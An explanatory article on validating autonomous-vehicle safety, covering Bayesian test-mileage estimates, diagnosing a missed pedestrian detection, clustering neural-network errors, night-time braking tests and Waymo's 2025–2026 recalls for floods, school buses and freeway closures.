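Some fleets have now covered distances of this order. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo recalls thousands of its driverless cars*, Waymo has collected data over 170 million miles of fully autonomous driving. Even if nobody had died in a crash during those miles, the upper bound on the death rate would be about 1.8 per 100 million miles, still well above the human rate of 1.09. Pedestrian crashes are common enough for a comparison, and by the company's own figures, Waymo's cars are 13 times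 safer than human drivers in those. But an average over every situation the cars have met can hide a dangerous class of scenarios, as the 300 random runs did.

### Counting earlier evidence

Strigini also objected that testers always know something about a car before they test it. He and his co-authors have worked on a way to include that knowledge.

In Bayesian inference, a team starts with a degree of belief in a claim and updates it as results come in. Stating the initial belief in full is hard because it requires a probability for every possible failure rate. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (Zhao, Robu and colleagues, 2019) used conservative Bayesian inference, which needs only a partial statement of that belief. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) explains that many sets of probabilities fit such a statement, and that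 the method uses the one that gives the least confidence in the claim.

Suppose component tests and simulation have made the team 90 per cent sure that the emergency brake fails in at most 0.1 per cent of runs. It wants to be 95 per cent sure that the brake fails in at most 1 per cent. In the least favourable case, the failure rate is 0.1 per cent if the team is right and barely above 1 per cent if it is wrong. After n successful runs, its confidence is:

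> 0.9 × 0.999ⁿ / (0.9 × 0.999ⁿ + 0.1 × 0.99ⁿ)

This reaches 95 per cent after 83 runs, compared with 299 runs without earlier evidence. But if the team starts out only 50 per cent sure, it needs 326 runs, because the method's assumptions are so cautious.

The initial confidence of 90 per cent is what reduces the number of runs, so someone has to justify that figure. If it rests on component tests with the 108 familiar combinations, the earlier evidence doesn't cover the child in costume, and the 83 new runs may not either. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) argues that machine learning rules out most established methods of assurance, which makes evidence from operation more important. Losing those methods also leaves a team with less to base its initial confidence on.

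*Safety Case Templates* suggests that high initial confidence could reduce the test mileage for self-driving cars to a feasible level, but only if every mile comes from the same version of the software. Because companies update their software often, Zhao and colleagues separately studied how the rate of human takeovers in Waymo's cars changed over 51 months of road tests.

Changes in the surroundings cause a similar problem. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) proposes giving evidence from an earlier operating area a reduced weight and combining it with results from the new area. For example, 200 successful runs from another city, each counted as a quarter of a run, would replace 50 of the 83 runs. The team needs to justify the weight it chooses, and a quarter would be too high if the new city has trams and the old one had none.

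### The flooded road

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car in San Antonio came to a flooded section of a road with a 40 mph (64 km/h) speed limit. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that it might not be able to cross but continued at reduced speed. AccuWeather's *Waymo suspends robotaxi service in 6 cities after floodwater incidents* (2026) reports that the flood swept the car into a creek.

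Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles for a defect that its filing describes as slowing without stopping for a flooded lane on higher-speed roads. The filing leaves the cause field blank and doesn't describe what tests Waymo had run, so it doesn't show whether the company had tested flooded roads before.

The description still shows how a reasonable set of tests could miss such a fault. The detector would have passed a component test, since it found the water. The vehicle might also have passed a test on a slow street, because the problem is limited to faster roads, according to the filing. The test has to combine deep water with a higher speed limit. A set of tests that covers every pair of levels would include this combination, provided that someone had listed both water depth and road type. The pass criterion matters just as much, because a car that slows down and then drives into the flood would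 pass a test that only required it to slow down for water.

The tests should also include shallow water, because a car that stops for any water at all would pass a test set with only deep water. FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo software recall issued after vehicle swept away by Texas floodwaters* reports that a Waymo car blocked a lane in Austin in early May, apparently because of water on the road. Witnesses said that human drivers got through in the next lane without trouble, though the water may not have been equally deep in both lanes.

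As an interim measure, Waymo used weather controls and map changes to restrict where and when its cars could drive. This added the assumption that the company would know about a flood risk before its cars reached the water. On 20 May, cars got stuck in flash floods in Atlanta. Waymo told the Atlanta Journal-Constitution that the flooding had begun before the weather service issued a flash flood advisory, but that such alerts are only one of its inputs (*Waymo Atlanta operations paused after robotaxis got stuck in flash floods*, 2026). It didn't answer the newspaper's question about floods without bad weather, such as from a burst water main. Such a flood would make a good test scenario, because a team working from weather records would be unlikely to think of it.

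Flooding was still a problem in November, when several cars caused traffic jams during a storm because they couldn't get through flooded streets (Campbell, 2026, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*). Stopping in the road may be better than driving into a creek, but a car that stops for shallow water can still fail a criterion for unneeded stopping.

Other combinations depend on the order of events. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* describes a collision in which a car followed a police officer's directions at a junction and something then temporarily hid the officer. A test in which the officer stays in view until the car has crossed would not include this situation. Testers could add it by parking a van where it briefly hides the officer as the car crosses.

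## Finding the cause of a failed vehicle test

Suppose the testers of the emergency brake have the dummy push a bicycle across the road at night, as the woman in Tempe did, while the car approaches at 50 km/h. The car hits the dummy in 9 of 20 runs. When the same dummy crosses at night without the bicycle, the car stops in all 20 runs.

The bicycle almost certainly matters. If it made no difference, the chance that all nine collisions in the 40 runs would involve it would be about 1 in 1,600. But the training data is only one possible cause, so the team should start with checks that take an evening before ordering more images of people pushing bicycles. Retraining should come last because it costs more and changes more.

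### Before blaming a component

The testers save the camera and radar recordings, note the software version and repeat the test without changing anything. At a failure rate of 45 per cent, five more runs have a 95 per cent chance of producing another collision. A failure that occurs once in 20 runs would need 59 runs for the same chance. If the collisions stop, something that nobody recorded has probably changed, such as dirt on the windscreen or the aim of the headlights, but the original nine collisions still count.

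The scenario must also lie within the operational design domain, which includes city streets at night at up to 50 km/h. The camera's contract requires only a clean windscreen and either street lighting or headlights. The team has to use the domain definition it wrote before the test, because excluding people with bicycles afterwards would reclassify the failure without fixing it.

### Replaying the images

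Next, the testers run the recorded images through the detector alone, on the car's control computer and on a developer's computer. If the detector marks the dummy in time during the replay but didn't during the drive, the fault probably arose in the car. The car's computer may have dropped images, for example, or run an older version of the network.

Here the detector makes the same mistakes in the replay. In the nine failed runs, it first marks the dummy at an average distance of 17 m. With the delays and braking in the contracts, the car needs 23 m to stop, so it hits the dummy at about 31 km/h. In four of the 11 successful runs, the detector first marks the dummy at between 23 and 25 m, which breaks its contract but still lets the car stop. The detector therefore failed in 13 of the 20 runs.

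The replay is valid only until the car starts to brake, because recorded images can't show what earlier braking would have changed.

### Replacing the detector's output

The testers now use a reference system to measure the dummy's correct position, and a program sends this position to the planner in place of the detector's output. The radar, planner and brakes work as before. The car stops in all 20 runs.

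The substitute marks shouldn't be better than the contract guarantees. If they begin 60 m away, the car may stop only because the planner received them 35 m earlier. They should begin at 25 m and arrive 20 times a second with the detector's usual delay of 0.1 s, since marks without a delay could hide a timing fault.

If the planner, radar or brakes had caused the collisions, the failure rate would still be about 45 per cent, and the chance of 20 successes in a row would be about 6 in a million. The fault therefore lies in the marks that the planner normally receives. The rest of the car may still have faults, because 20 successes are consistent with a failure rate of up to 14 per cent.

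Hoss and colleagues distinguish errors of existence, state and classification, and marks can contain any of them. For example, the software can miss a person, underestimate their speed or classify a pedestrian as a cyclist. The testers can correct one kind of error at a time. In Tempe, a correct class might have helped more than a correct position. In the invented case, the detector misses the dummy, so supplying the missing marks is enough.

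### Was the person visible?

The correct positions came from the reference system, so the 20 successes don't show that the camera images contained enough information to find the dummy. If the dummy was a black shape on a black background, more training wouldn't help. The project would need better headlights, another camera or a lower speed at night.

To check for a sensor limit, the team asks people who weren't at the test to look at 180 images, 20 from each failed run, taken while the dummy was between 39 and 25 m away. The team mixes in images of the same road without the dummy, and the viewers draw a box around anyone they see. Suppose they find the dummy in 171 of the 180 images and mark nobody on the empty road. The images then contained enough information to detect the dummy, so a sensor limit is an unlikely explanation.

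If the viewers had found the dummy in only a few images, the result would have been less conclusive, because a network can use differences in brightness that are too faint for people to see on a screen. A second sensor, such as a laser scanner, can show that nothing stood between the car and the dummy. But a laser scanner supplies its own light, so it can't show how much the camera recorded.

### Comparing cameras and varying one factor

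The car's images may still differ from those used in training. A new windscreen can blur them slightly, and a camera software update might remove the thin outline of a leg along with the noise. To check this, the testers mount the camera that recorded the training data beside the car's camera and run both sets of images through the detector. If the detector misses the dummy equally often in both, a changed camera is an unlikely cause.

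The testers can now look for the circumstance that triggers the misses. Since the fault lies in the marks, they don't need the car to brake by itself. A driver approaches at 20 km/h and stops 10 m short of the dummy, while the detector runs in the background. The testers note the distance at which it first marks the dummy. This is more informative than a pass or a fail, so five approaches per setup may be enough:

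| Setup | Average distance at first mark |
|---|---|
| Bicycle between the car and the dummy, at night | 22 m |
| The same, with the bicycle's reflectors covered | 22 m |
| The same, with a pram instead of the bicycle | 23 m |
| The same as the first row, but by day | 45 m |
| Dummy between the car and the bicycle, at night | 37 m |
| Dummy alone, at night | 38 m |

(The distances are comparable with each other but not quite with those at 50 km/h, because a slower car records more images per metre.)

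The reflectors make no difference, and a pram causes almost as much trouble as a bicycle. The detector seems to have difficulty detecting people whose legs are behind a wheeled frame, but only in the dark. Ordering images of people pushing bicycles would have left out prams, and most of the images might have shown daylight.

A real person should also stand behind the bicycle while the car is parked 25 m away, in case the detector's problem is with the dummy's legs.

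### Three kinds of inadequate training

The team should check the labels in the training data before counting the images. If labellers treated a person pushing a bicycle as part of the bicycle, the detector has learned to do the same, and adding more images labelled this way would make it worse.

If the labels are correct, training may have been inadequate in one of three ways:

- **Nobody thought of the class.** Neither the scenario list nor the data requirements mention people behind wheeled frames at night, and any images of them are in the dataset by accident.
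- **The team knew about the class, but examples are scarce.** The requirement asks for 50 encounters, for instance, and the dataset has four.
- **The examples are there, but the network hasn't learned from them.** The dataset has enough varied, correctly labelled encounters on paper, and the detector still misses these people.

All three could produce the same nine collisions. The team needs documents written before the test to tell an overlooked class from a scarce one. The answer also depends on how precisely the list describes the class. Suppose it includes "person pushing a bicycle", and the dataset has 50 such encounters by day and four at night. If the requirement was 50 at night, the night examples are scarce. If the requirement didn't specify night, the developers knew about people pushing bicycles but overlooked encounters with them in the dark.

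If the training set has enough examples, the team can run the detector on them. If it misses people in these images too, training may have given the class too little weight, or the network may be too small. If it finds people in these images but misses them on the track, it has probably learned details specific to the images, such as the one street where the team staged them.

This distinction matters for the claim that vehicle tests can validate the developers' understanding, because only an overlooked class is a gap in that understanding. In the other two cases, the fault arose at a later step between understanding and behaviour.

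So far the team has only a plausible explanation. To test it, the team retrains the detector on additional night-time encounters with people behind bicycles and prams, and trains a second copy on the same number of other night-time encounters. If only the first copy marks the dummy in time, the cause was probably the missing class. If both improve equally, the detector may just have needed more night-time images.

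### What each result points to

With a different fault, the same checks would have given different results:

| Cause | Result that points to it |
|---|---|
| Undertrained class | People find the person in the recorded images and the labels are correct, but the detector misses this class far more often than others |
| Wrong labels | Labellers left people in this class unmarked or gave them the wrong class, and the detector makes the same mistakes |
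| Sensor limit | Nothing blocks the view, but people can't find the person in the recorded images either |
| Changed camera or image processing | The detector finds the person in images from the camera used for training, but not in the car's images of the same approach |
| Timing or fusion fault | The detector marks the person in time in the replay, but during the drive the marks reach the planner late or the matching radar echo is missing |
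| Planner fault | The car hits the person although correct marks and radar echoes reach the planner in time |
| Wrong requirement | Every component meets its contract, but the car still hits the person |

Causes can also occur together. If the camera images are slightly blurred and the training data has few people with bicycles, the detector might work despite either problem alone but fail when both are present. Correcting one would then stop the collisions, and the team might never look for the other.

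### Sorting errors by cause

A vehicle test produces a few failures, whereas a component test can produce thousands of images that a network got wrong. Reviewing all these images takes a long time, so researchers have tried to group them by cause automatically.

*Supporting DNN Safety Analysis and Retraining through Heatmap-based Unsupervised Learning* (Fahmy, Pastore and colleagues, 2020) describes a method that makes a heatmap for every image a network got wrong, recording how much each neuron contributed to the output. The method calculates how different each pair of heatmaps is and repeatedly merges the most similar groups. An engineer then looks at a few images from each group and tries to work out what they have in common.

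They tested the method on six networks. Four monitor a driver's face, for example to detect where the driver is looking or whether their eyes are closed. The other two recognise traffic signs and eyeglasses. Each network made between 506 and 5,371 errors, which the method sorted into 14 to 71 groups. An engineer who looked at five images per group would see between 1.5 and 23 per cent of the errors.

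To test whether the groups corresponded to causes, Fahmy and colleagues used simulated images, for which they knew settings such as the angle of the head. They listed values likely to cause errors, such as a head turned completely to one side. They counted a group as explained if one of these settings varied much less within the group than across all the error images, and its average within the group was close to a listed value. This was true of 13 of 15 groups for gaze direction and 15 of 17 for head position, but only 8 of 14 for closed eyes.

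The two unexplained groups of images for head position may be the most useful result. They showed white teeth, which never appeared in the training images. Teeth weren't on the researchers' list of likely causes, so a check limited to that list would have missed them.

More training data couldn't fix the failures in other groups. The gaze network could output only eight directions, none of them straight ahead, so it was wrong whenever the eye looked at the centre. Engineers would have to add an output for straight ahead. This would count as a wrong requirement in the table of causes.

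This experiment couldn't show how many causes the method had missed, because nobody knew all the causes. In *Supporting Safety Analysis of Image-processing DNNs through Clustering-based Approaches*, Attaoui, Fahmy and colleagues (2023) therefore created errors with known causes. They took images that six networks had processed correctly and altered each image in one of nine ways until the networks failed. For example, they darkened or blurred an image, drew a mask on the driver's face or put an unfamiliar object, such as a washing machine, on the back seat. They then compared 99 ways of grouping the errors.

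The best methods described each image with a network trained on a large collection of general photographs, then grouped images with similar descriptions, without using heatmaps. *Black-box Safety Analysis and Retraining of DNNs based on Feature Extraction* (2022) had introduced this approach. In one method's groups, an average of 94.3 per cent of the images shared a cause. For 96.7 per cent of the causes, at least one group consisted almost entirely of images with that cause.

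The methods based on heatmaps averaged 70 per cent at most. Attaoui and colleagues suggest that this is because a heatmap mainly shows which parts of an image influenced the output, while darkness and blur affect the whole image. Two dark images can therefore have very different heatmaps, which would make it harder to find the cause of failures at night.

Results were weakest for the network that monitors the back seat, the only one with unfamiliar objects among its causes of error. Of the four methods with the best overall coverage, one had a nearly pure group for two of this network's five causes, and the others had one for three, four and all five. Groups tended to become less pure when a cause accounted for less than 18 per cent of the errors, although the paper describes its best methods as reliable for rare causes. This weakness is important because critical scenarios are often rare.

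Both studies tested networks alone, and Attaoui and colleagues leave tests of complete systems to future work. An engineer still has to identify the cause. Similar images may fail for different reasons, such as missing training data or wrong labels, and the grouping can't distinguish these reasons.

For the emergency brake, grouping could show how broad the undertrained class is. The nine failed runs all show the same dummy on the same road, but the team could group their images with those that the detector missed in component tests. If the images from the failed runs end up in a group with people behind prams and shopping trolleys, the undertrained class probably includes those people too, and the team can learn this without another night of track tests.

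### Reflective clothing

An outside tester can buy the car but usually can't access its images, software or training data. In January 2025, the US Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) published tests of three 2023 cars, the Honda CR-V, Mazda CX-5 and Subaru Forester. In *A case study of nighttime pedestrian automatic emergency braking performance* (Kidd and Spivey, 2025), each car drove at 40 km/h in the dark towards an adult dummy crossing the road from one side or the other.

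The dummy wore white clothing, black clothing, or black clothing with either a reflective jacket or reflective strips on its limbs and joints. The crossing was unlit, lit at 10 lux, or lit at the 20 lux that US guidance recommends. Kidd and Spivey tested 24 combinations with low beams and two more with high beams and black clothing. They ran each combination up to three times, but stopped early if the car clearly wasn't responding or if two runs in a row gave the same clear result.

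In total there were 167 runs. The CR-V hit the dummy in 84 per cent of its runs and the CX-5 in 88 per cent, while the Forester hit it only once in 53 runs. IIHS's *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* (2025) gives the average reduction in speed. With low beams, the results for the two cars that struggled were:

| Car | Lighting | Black | Reflective jacket | Reflective strips | White |
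|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CR-V | None | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| CR-V | 10 lux | 9% | 0% | 0% | 95% |
| CR-V | 20 lux | 39% | 0% | 0% | 62% |
| CX-5 | None | 30% | 53% | 0% | 38% |
| CX-5 | 10 lux | 31% | 58% | 0% | 33% |
| CX-5 | 20 lux | 84% | 62% | 0% | 32% |

The effect of reflective strips is clearest in the CX-5's results at 20 lux. The car slowed by 84 per cent when the dummy wore black, but not at all when the same clothing had reflective strips. The effect of the strips can't be judged from the CR-V's results without lighting, because with low beams it didn't slow for any clothing.

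Each car had only about two runs per combination, and Kidd and Spivey didn't test for statistical significance, so some of the differences may be due to chance. The result for the strips is more convincing, because neither car slowed in any run with them, whatever the lighting.

Kidd and Spivey acknowledge that it is unclear why the two cars didn't respond to the strips. They suggest that the strips may have broken up the human outline, so the systems registered separate segments instead of a person. They also say that the sensors may be inadequate or the detection software too sensitive to changes in appearance. Standard dummies might encourage such narrow designs. The dummies in IIHS's standard test wear black shirts and blue trousers, and the CR-V had earned an "advanced" rating in the night-time version.

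AAA's *Performance of Pedestrian Automatic Emergency Braking Systems* (2025), from the American motoring organisation, describes a similar test of four newer cars. The dummy wore either ordinary clothing or a fluorescent shirt and trousers with reflective material, like those of road workers. At night, with low beams and no street lighting, the cars avoided the dummy this often:

| Car | Ordinary clothing | High-visibility clothing |
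|---|---|---|
| Honda Accord | 2 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Toyota Camry | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Chevrolet Malibu | 1 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Tesla Model 3 | 4 of 5 | 5 of 5 |

Overall, the cars avoided 12 collisions with ordinary clothing and 13 with high-visibility clothing, so the Accord's result is not visible in the totals. The Accord braked in three of the five runs with ordinary clothing and in none with high-visibility clothing. On its own, this is weak evidence that clothing affected the Accord's braking, because if clothing made no difference, all three runs in which it braked would still be ones with ordinary clothing about one time in 12.

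By day, the Accord avoided the dummy in every run with either kind of clothing. So if the difference at night is real, the reflected headlights are a more likely trigger than the fluorescent colour.

IIHS and AAA could repeat the failures and vary the clothing and lighting, but they couldn't replay the car's images, replace the detector's output or inspect the training data. The CX-5's detector may have been trained on too few examples of people wearing reflective strips. The camera may have reduced its exposure because of the bright strips, so the body between them disappeared from the image. Or the planner may ignore bright reflective objects because engineers didn't want the car to brake for road signs. In each case, an outside tester would see only that the car didn't slow down.

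The Forester's results show that a car can stop for a person wearing reflective strips, but not that the other two cars' cameras recorded enough information for those cars to stop.

A car's warnings sometimes help narrow down the cause of a failure. In AAA's five daytime runs with the dummy in ordinary clothing, the Model 3 warned its driver every time, when the dummy was 24 to 27 m away, but never applied its automatic emergency brake. In three runs it avoided the dummy because the driver released the accelerator and regenerative braking slowed the car. In the other two it hit the dummy at about 26 km/h. The warnings suggest that the car had detected the dummy in time, so inadequate training on pedestrians is an unlikely explanation. AAA would have needed the car's internal logs to find out why it didn't brake.

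## Retraining and testing whether the repair holds

The car hit the dummy with the bicycle because its emergency braking function had been trained on too few images of people behind wheeled frames at night. The obvious repair is to add more such images. The team could also change how it trains the network, add a rule or a second sensor, or limit where and how fast the car drives.

### Choosing a repair

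Adding training data works well when an object class is missing or scarce, because it removes the cause of the failure and leaves the rest of the car unchanged. Recording real encounters is slow, since staging 200 of them at 15 minutes each takes 50 hours of darkness on a closed road, and someone then has to label the images. Synthetic images can add hundreds of different bicycles, prams and coats for much less money, but the team still needs real encounters to check that the network handles spokes lit by real headlights.

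If the dataset already has enough good examples, the team can change the training objective so that errors on this class count for more, which requires no new recordings. But because the network has a limited size, improving its performance on people behind bicycles may worsen its performance on other cases.

A rule works whatever the network has learned. For example, the planner could order full braking whenever the radar tracks something moving into the car's path at walking pace for half a second, even if the detector finds no person there. If the radar picks up the person at 40 m, a car at 50 km/h still has 33 m left after that half-second, which is enough to stop. Engineers can read such a rule and test its limits, and it also covers object classes that nobody has listed. The drawback is that the car will now also brake for a bin rolling in the wind.

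A second sensor also helps with unlisted classes, and it's the natural choice if the camera images didn't contain enough information. A thermal camera would detect a warm body without headlights. However, it adds to the cost of every car and does nothing for cars already sold. It also introduces the assumption that a person is warmer than the road, but on a summer evening the two can be about equally warm.

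Restricting the function to lower speeds is the quickest repair. Suppose the detector first marked the dummy at 14 m or more in every test. The formula for the detection distance then gives a top speed of about 33 km/h, which a driverless car could keep to at night. But the emergency brake assists a human driver, who can still drive at 50 km/h. Limiting the brake's operational design domain to 33 km/h at night would make the manual more accurate without making anyone who crosses the road safer.

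These repairs can be made in sequence. A driverless fleet might slow down tonight, get the rule next week and get the retrained detector in two months. Each step needs its own test, because the vehicles could pass with the rule in place even if the retrained detector is no better than the old one.

### Experiments with difficult driving cases

Some evidence suggests that choosing training cases well matters more than having more of them. In *Embedding Synthetic Off-Policy Experience for Autonomous Driving via Zero-Shot Curricula* (2022), Bronstein, Srinivasan and colleagues at Waymo trained a planner to imitate recorded driving. A planner trained on a tenth of the data did as well as one trained on all of it. They then used recordings from Waymo's fleet to build a model that predicts how difficult a situation is, and prioritised difficult situations in training. Still using a tenth of the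 data, this planner had 15 per cent fewer collisions in closed-loop tests than one trained on all of it and kept to its route 14 per cent better.

Lu, Fu and colleagues (2022), also largely at Waymo, changed the training objective instead. *Imitation Is Not Enough* combined imitation with reinforcement learning, in which the planner learns by trial and error from simple rewards. They trained the planner on more than 100,000 miles of city driving and sorted the test scenarios by how likely a collision was. Imitation alone did well in the easy scenarios, which the recordings covered thoroughly. The combination reduced failures by more than 38 per cent in the hardest scenarios, a gain that would have been easy to overlook without the sorting.

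A more recent experiment, *RAD* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2025), trained a planner on harder scenes. It turned 4,305 risky stretches of recorded driving into three-dimensional scenes that a simulated car can drive through, then used 3,968 for reinforcement learning and 337 for testing. The resulting model had about a third of the collision rate of models trained by imitation alone. The test scenes were new to the model, so it can't have done this by memorising particular streets, but it may still have adapted to the way the software draws them.

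All three experiments measured their results in simulation, so they don't show how a real car would behave after the same training. Bronstein and colleagues' 15 per cent is also an average, so collisions could have become more frequent in some class of scenarios even though the average fell.

### Why the old test is no longer enough

After retraining, the team repeats the failed test and the car stops in all 20 runs. Another collision would have shown that the repair had failed. The 20 stops are much weaker evidence that it worked, because the team chose its new training images with this test in mind. If some of those images came from the same track, the detector may have learned only to recognise this dummy beside this fence.

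The test can lose its value even if none of its images go into training. Suppose the team trains ten versions of the detector, and with each one the car would still hit the dummy in 10 per cent of runs. A single version has a 12 per cent chance of completing 20 runs without a collision. If the versions fail independently, the chance that at least one of the ten does so is 73 per cent, and the team will want to release that version.

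Hold-out scenarios avoid both problems, as long as the people who choose the data and the version don't know them. Some should belong to the same class as the failed test but differ in everything that shouldn't matter, such as the make of bicycle, the street and the direction of crossing. Others should come from neighbouring classes, where the same weakness might appear in another form. There should also be scenes that resemble the failed test but call for no braking. For the retrained detector, the results might be:

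| Scenario at night, 20 runs each | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| The failed test | 9 collisions | 0 collisions |
| Other bicycles and prams on another street | 8 collisions | 1 collision |
| Person behind a shopping trolley or walking frame | 7 collisions | 6 collisions |
| Bicycle leaning on a post at the kerb, nobody near it | 0 false stops | 3 false stops |

The second row shows that the repair carries over to other streets. The third suggests that the detector has learned to detect people behind the bicycles and prams in the new data, but still has difficulty when something else hides their legs. The last row shows a side effect. Most of the new images with a bicycle also had a person behind it, so the network may now treat the bicycle itself as a sign of a person.

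The team has to be told that the car fails for people with walking frames before it can fix the problem, and from then on those scenarios no longer count as a hold-out. Whoever keeps the hold-out scenarios therefore needs others in reserve. It also helps to report no more than necessary. Developers can work from the finding that the car fails for some people behind wheeled objects. If they also got a video of each run, they could buy the same walking frame and train on it.

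### A better average and a worse class

A regression is a fault that a change introduces into something that worked before. In ordinary software, engineers can often work out which functions a change affects. But retraining a network can change its output for any image, so the team has to check for regressions even in classes the repair did not target.

This would take far too long on the track. But the team can replay recorded approaches through the old and the new detector, and count an approach as a failure if the first mark comes too late for the car to stop. With 200 deliberately difficult approaches per class, the result might look like this:

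| Class | Old detector | New detector | Release rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult on foot, day | 2 | 1 | Met |
| Adult on foot, night | 9 | 5 | Met |
| Person behind a bicycle or pram, night | 88 | 8 | Met |
| Child between parked cars, dusk | 11 | 8 | Met |
| Wheelchair user, day | 3 | 14 | Broken |
| All 1,000 approaches | 113 | 36 | |

Failures fall by two-thirds overall but rise from 1.5 to 7 per cent for wheelchair users. The new images might have taught the network to expect an upright person behind the wheels.

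The team wrote its release rule before the comparison and applies it to each class separately. No class may have more than 10 failures in 200 approaches, and no class may become clearly worse than before. Without the second condition, a class could go from one failure to nine and still pass. The new detector violates both conditions.

Whether the new detector is clearly worse on a class depends on the approaches where the two detectors disagree. Suppose the new one fails in 12 approaches with wheelchair users that the old one handled, and the old one fails in one that the new one handles. If the two were equally good, a split at least this lopsided against the new detector would occur about once in 600 tests. For a list of 50 classes, a threshold of 1 in 20 is too loose, because two or three classes would look worse by luck alone. The team should test any class that looks worse on new approaches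 before rejecting the release.

The total also depends on how many approaches the team chose for each class. If wheelchair users by day are ten times as common on the road as people pushing bicycles or prams at night, the new detector would fail more often than the old one across these two classes combined.

A reasonable argument against such a strict rule is that, while the team works on wheelchair users, the cars on the road keep the old detector, which fails in 44 per cent of the approaches with bicycles and prams. One compromise is to run both detectors and brake if either marks a person, but this causes more false stops and needs a faster computer. In any case, someone has to decide openly whether to trade one group's safety for another's, because with a release rule based on the total, the team would make that trade without noticing.

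### Waymo and the school buses

In Texas, drivers must stop and stay stopped for a school bus that has its red lights flashing or its stop arm out. In autumn 2025, Waymo's driverless cars repeatedly failed to do so.

NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October 2025, after a video from Atlanta showed a Waymo going around a stopped school bus. According to the agency, the car passed the bus's crossing arm close to children getting off, then drove along the bus's whole left side, past the stop arm. NHTSA thought similar earlier incidents were likely, because the fleet was driving about two million miles a week. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that the Austin school district recorded 19 violations and schools in Atlanta recorded six. In one of the Austin cases, the car stopped briefly, then drove on while a student was crossing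 the street.

Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes what looks like a regression. The cars already had features to keep them from obstructing buses and other priority vehicles. The release of 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicts other road users' intentions. After that change, the software could wrongly classify a car waiting for a school bus as an obstacle to the bus or another priority vehicle, and the car would drive on with the stop arm still out. Waymo says this behaviour appeared only with the August release.

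Both the old release and the new one could have passed a test that ended when the car came to a halt. To expose this fault, the testers would have had to leave the bus standing with its lights flashing and wait, perhaps with other vehicles around it.

Waymo traced the first known case to 22 September, about a week after it installed the release widely. The car slowed to 5 mph (8 km/h) for a bus and then continued. Engineers found the cause in October, and on 30 October a safety committee decided to send out a correction before the next regular release. The correction stopped the software from prioritising "don't block the bus" over "stay where you are". Waymo installed it between 5 and 17 November, after what it calls successful validation, and filed the recall for 3,067 vehicles on 10 December. It knew of no collisions.

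TTNews' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems* reports that the Austin school district counted five violations that occurred after Waymo assured it on 5 November that updates were under way. Some cars didn't get the update until 17 November, so these violations don't prove that the correction failed. The district had also asked Waymo to stop driving while buses were picking up children, which would have protected the children whether or not the new software worked. On 24 November, Topka, the head of NHTSA's defects office, asked Waymo whether it had stopped driving at those times or planned to.

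### The remote operator's answer

On the morning of 12 January 2026, almost two months after the update, another Waymo passed a school bus in Austin. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account. The bus had its red lights flashing and both stop arms out while children were getting on. The Waymo, coming from the opposite direction, was the first vehicle to stop. It then prompted a remote assistant, a person who can advise the car from a distance, to say whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant, in Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past the bus. Five human-driven cars also passed it. Nobody was hurt.

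The car had stopped where it should, so this isn't obviously the fault that Waymo had corrected in November. The remote assistant made the immediate error, and training the network on more images of school buses would not have corrected the assistant's answer, although a better-trained network might have recognised the signals without help. A vehicle test in which a trackside engineer always gives the right answer would miss this failure. Because the remote assistant is part of the complete system, the test should include one working with the usual video quality and workload, and some runs in which the assistant's answer is deliberately wrong.

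### The recall query

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, a type of investigation, into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to find out whether the correction was adequate and what caused the later incidents. Most of the incidents it had identified happened after 17 November 2025. NHTSA hasn't concluded that the correction failed. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026), a post on a little-known website, quotes the filing's phrase "a large number of reported incidents" and notes that the total isn't public.

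Without the total and the dates, outsiders can't tell whether the incidents became rarer. About nine weeks passed between the wide release of the faulty software and the end of the update, but almost a year passed between the update and the query. Suppose there were 20 incidents before the end of the update and 30 after. The weekly rate fell by almost three-quarters if the 30 were spread over the whole year, but rose if they all happened by the end of January. A fair comparison would also need the number of stopped school buses the cars met in each period.

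The Straits Times quotes Waymo's reply that it has made "significant improvements" around school buses and has had no citations since March 2026. That is encouraging, but not every incident leads to a citation. According to Waymo's recall report, the case of 22 September 2025 led to none, and the report links only 12 citations to the fault, while the two school districts recorded 25 violations. The months since March also include the summer holidays, when there are few school buses to pass.

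Nothing published so far shows that training was the cause. The cause field in this recall report is also blank, so it is unclear whether the new prediction method involved retraining. The correction it describes concerns priorities. The later incidents may have several causes, including a wrong answer from a person.

### Closed lanes on the freeway

Waymo's trouble with construction zones shows how a repair can work for the cases that prompted it but not for similar ones. The first six known entries into closed construction zones happened in Phoenix on 11 and 19 April 2026. According to the recall report published by NHTSA, the cars drove past ramp closure signs and into pre-planned construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how the cars learned of closures and responded to them.

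On 18 May, seven Waymo cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into freeway lanes under construction. They were already on the freeway, so a sign at the ramp wouldn't have kept them out. Waymo restricted freeway driving again the next day. On 16 June it began installing new software meant to recognise construction zones better, give them more weight relative to other hazards and slow the car if it might be in one. Freeway driving resumed from 25 June.

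The third series came in autumn. *Taxi không người lái lại mắc 2 lỗi an toàn lớn*, an article in the Vietnamese newspaper Tiền Phong, gives the figures from Waymo's November recall. Between 1 October and 6 November, eight cars failed to recognise lanes closed off by cones, patrol cars or construction vehicles. Waymo tightened its operating limits on 6 November, but three more cars entered a coned-off construction area on 9 November. Waymo added further restrictions over the next two days. None of the 11 entries led to a collision or an injury. The count begins in October, so it doesn't show how well the June software performed over the summer.

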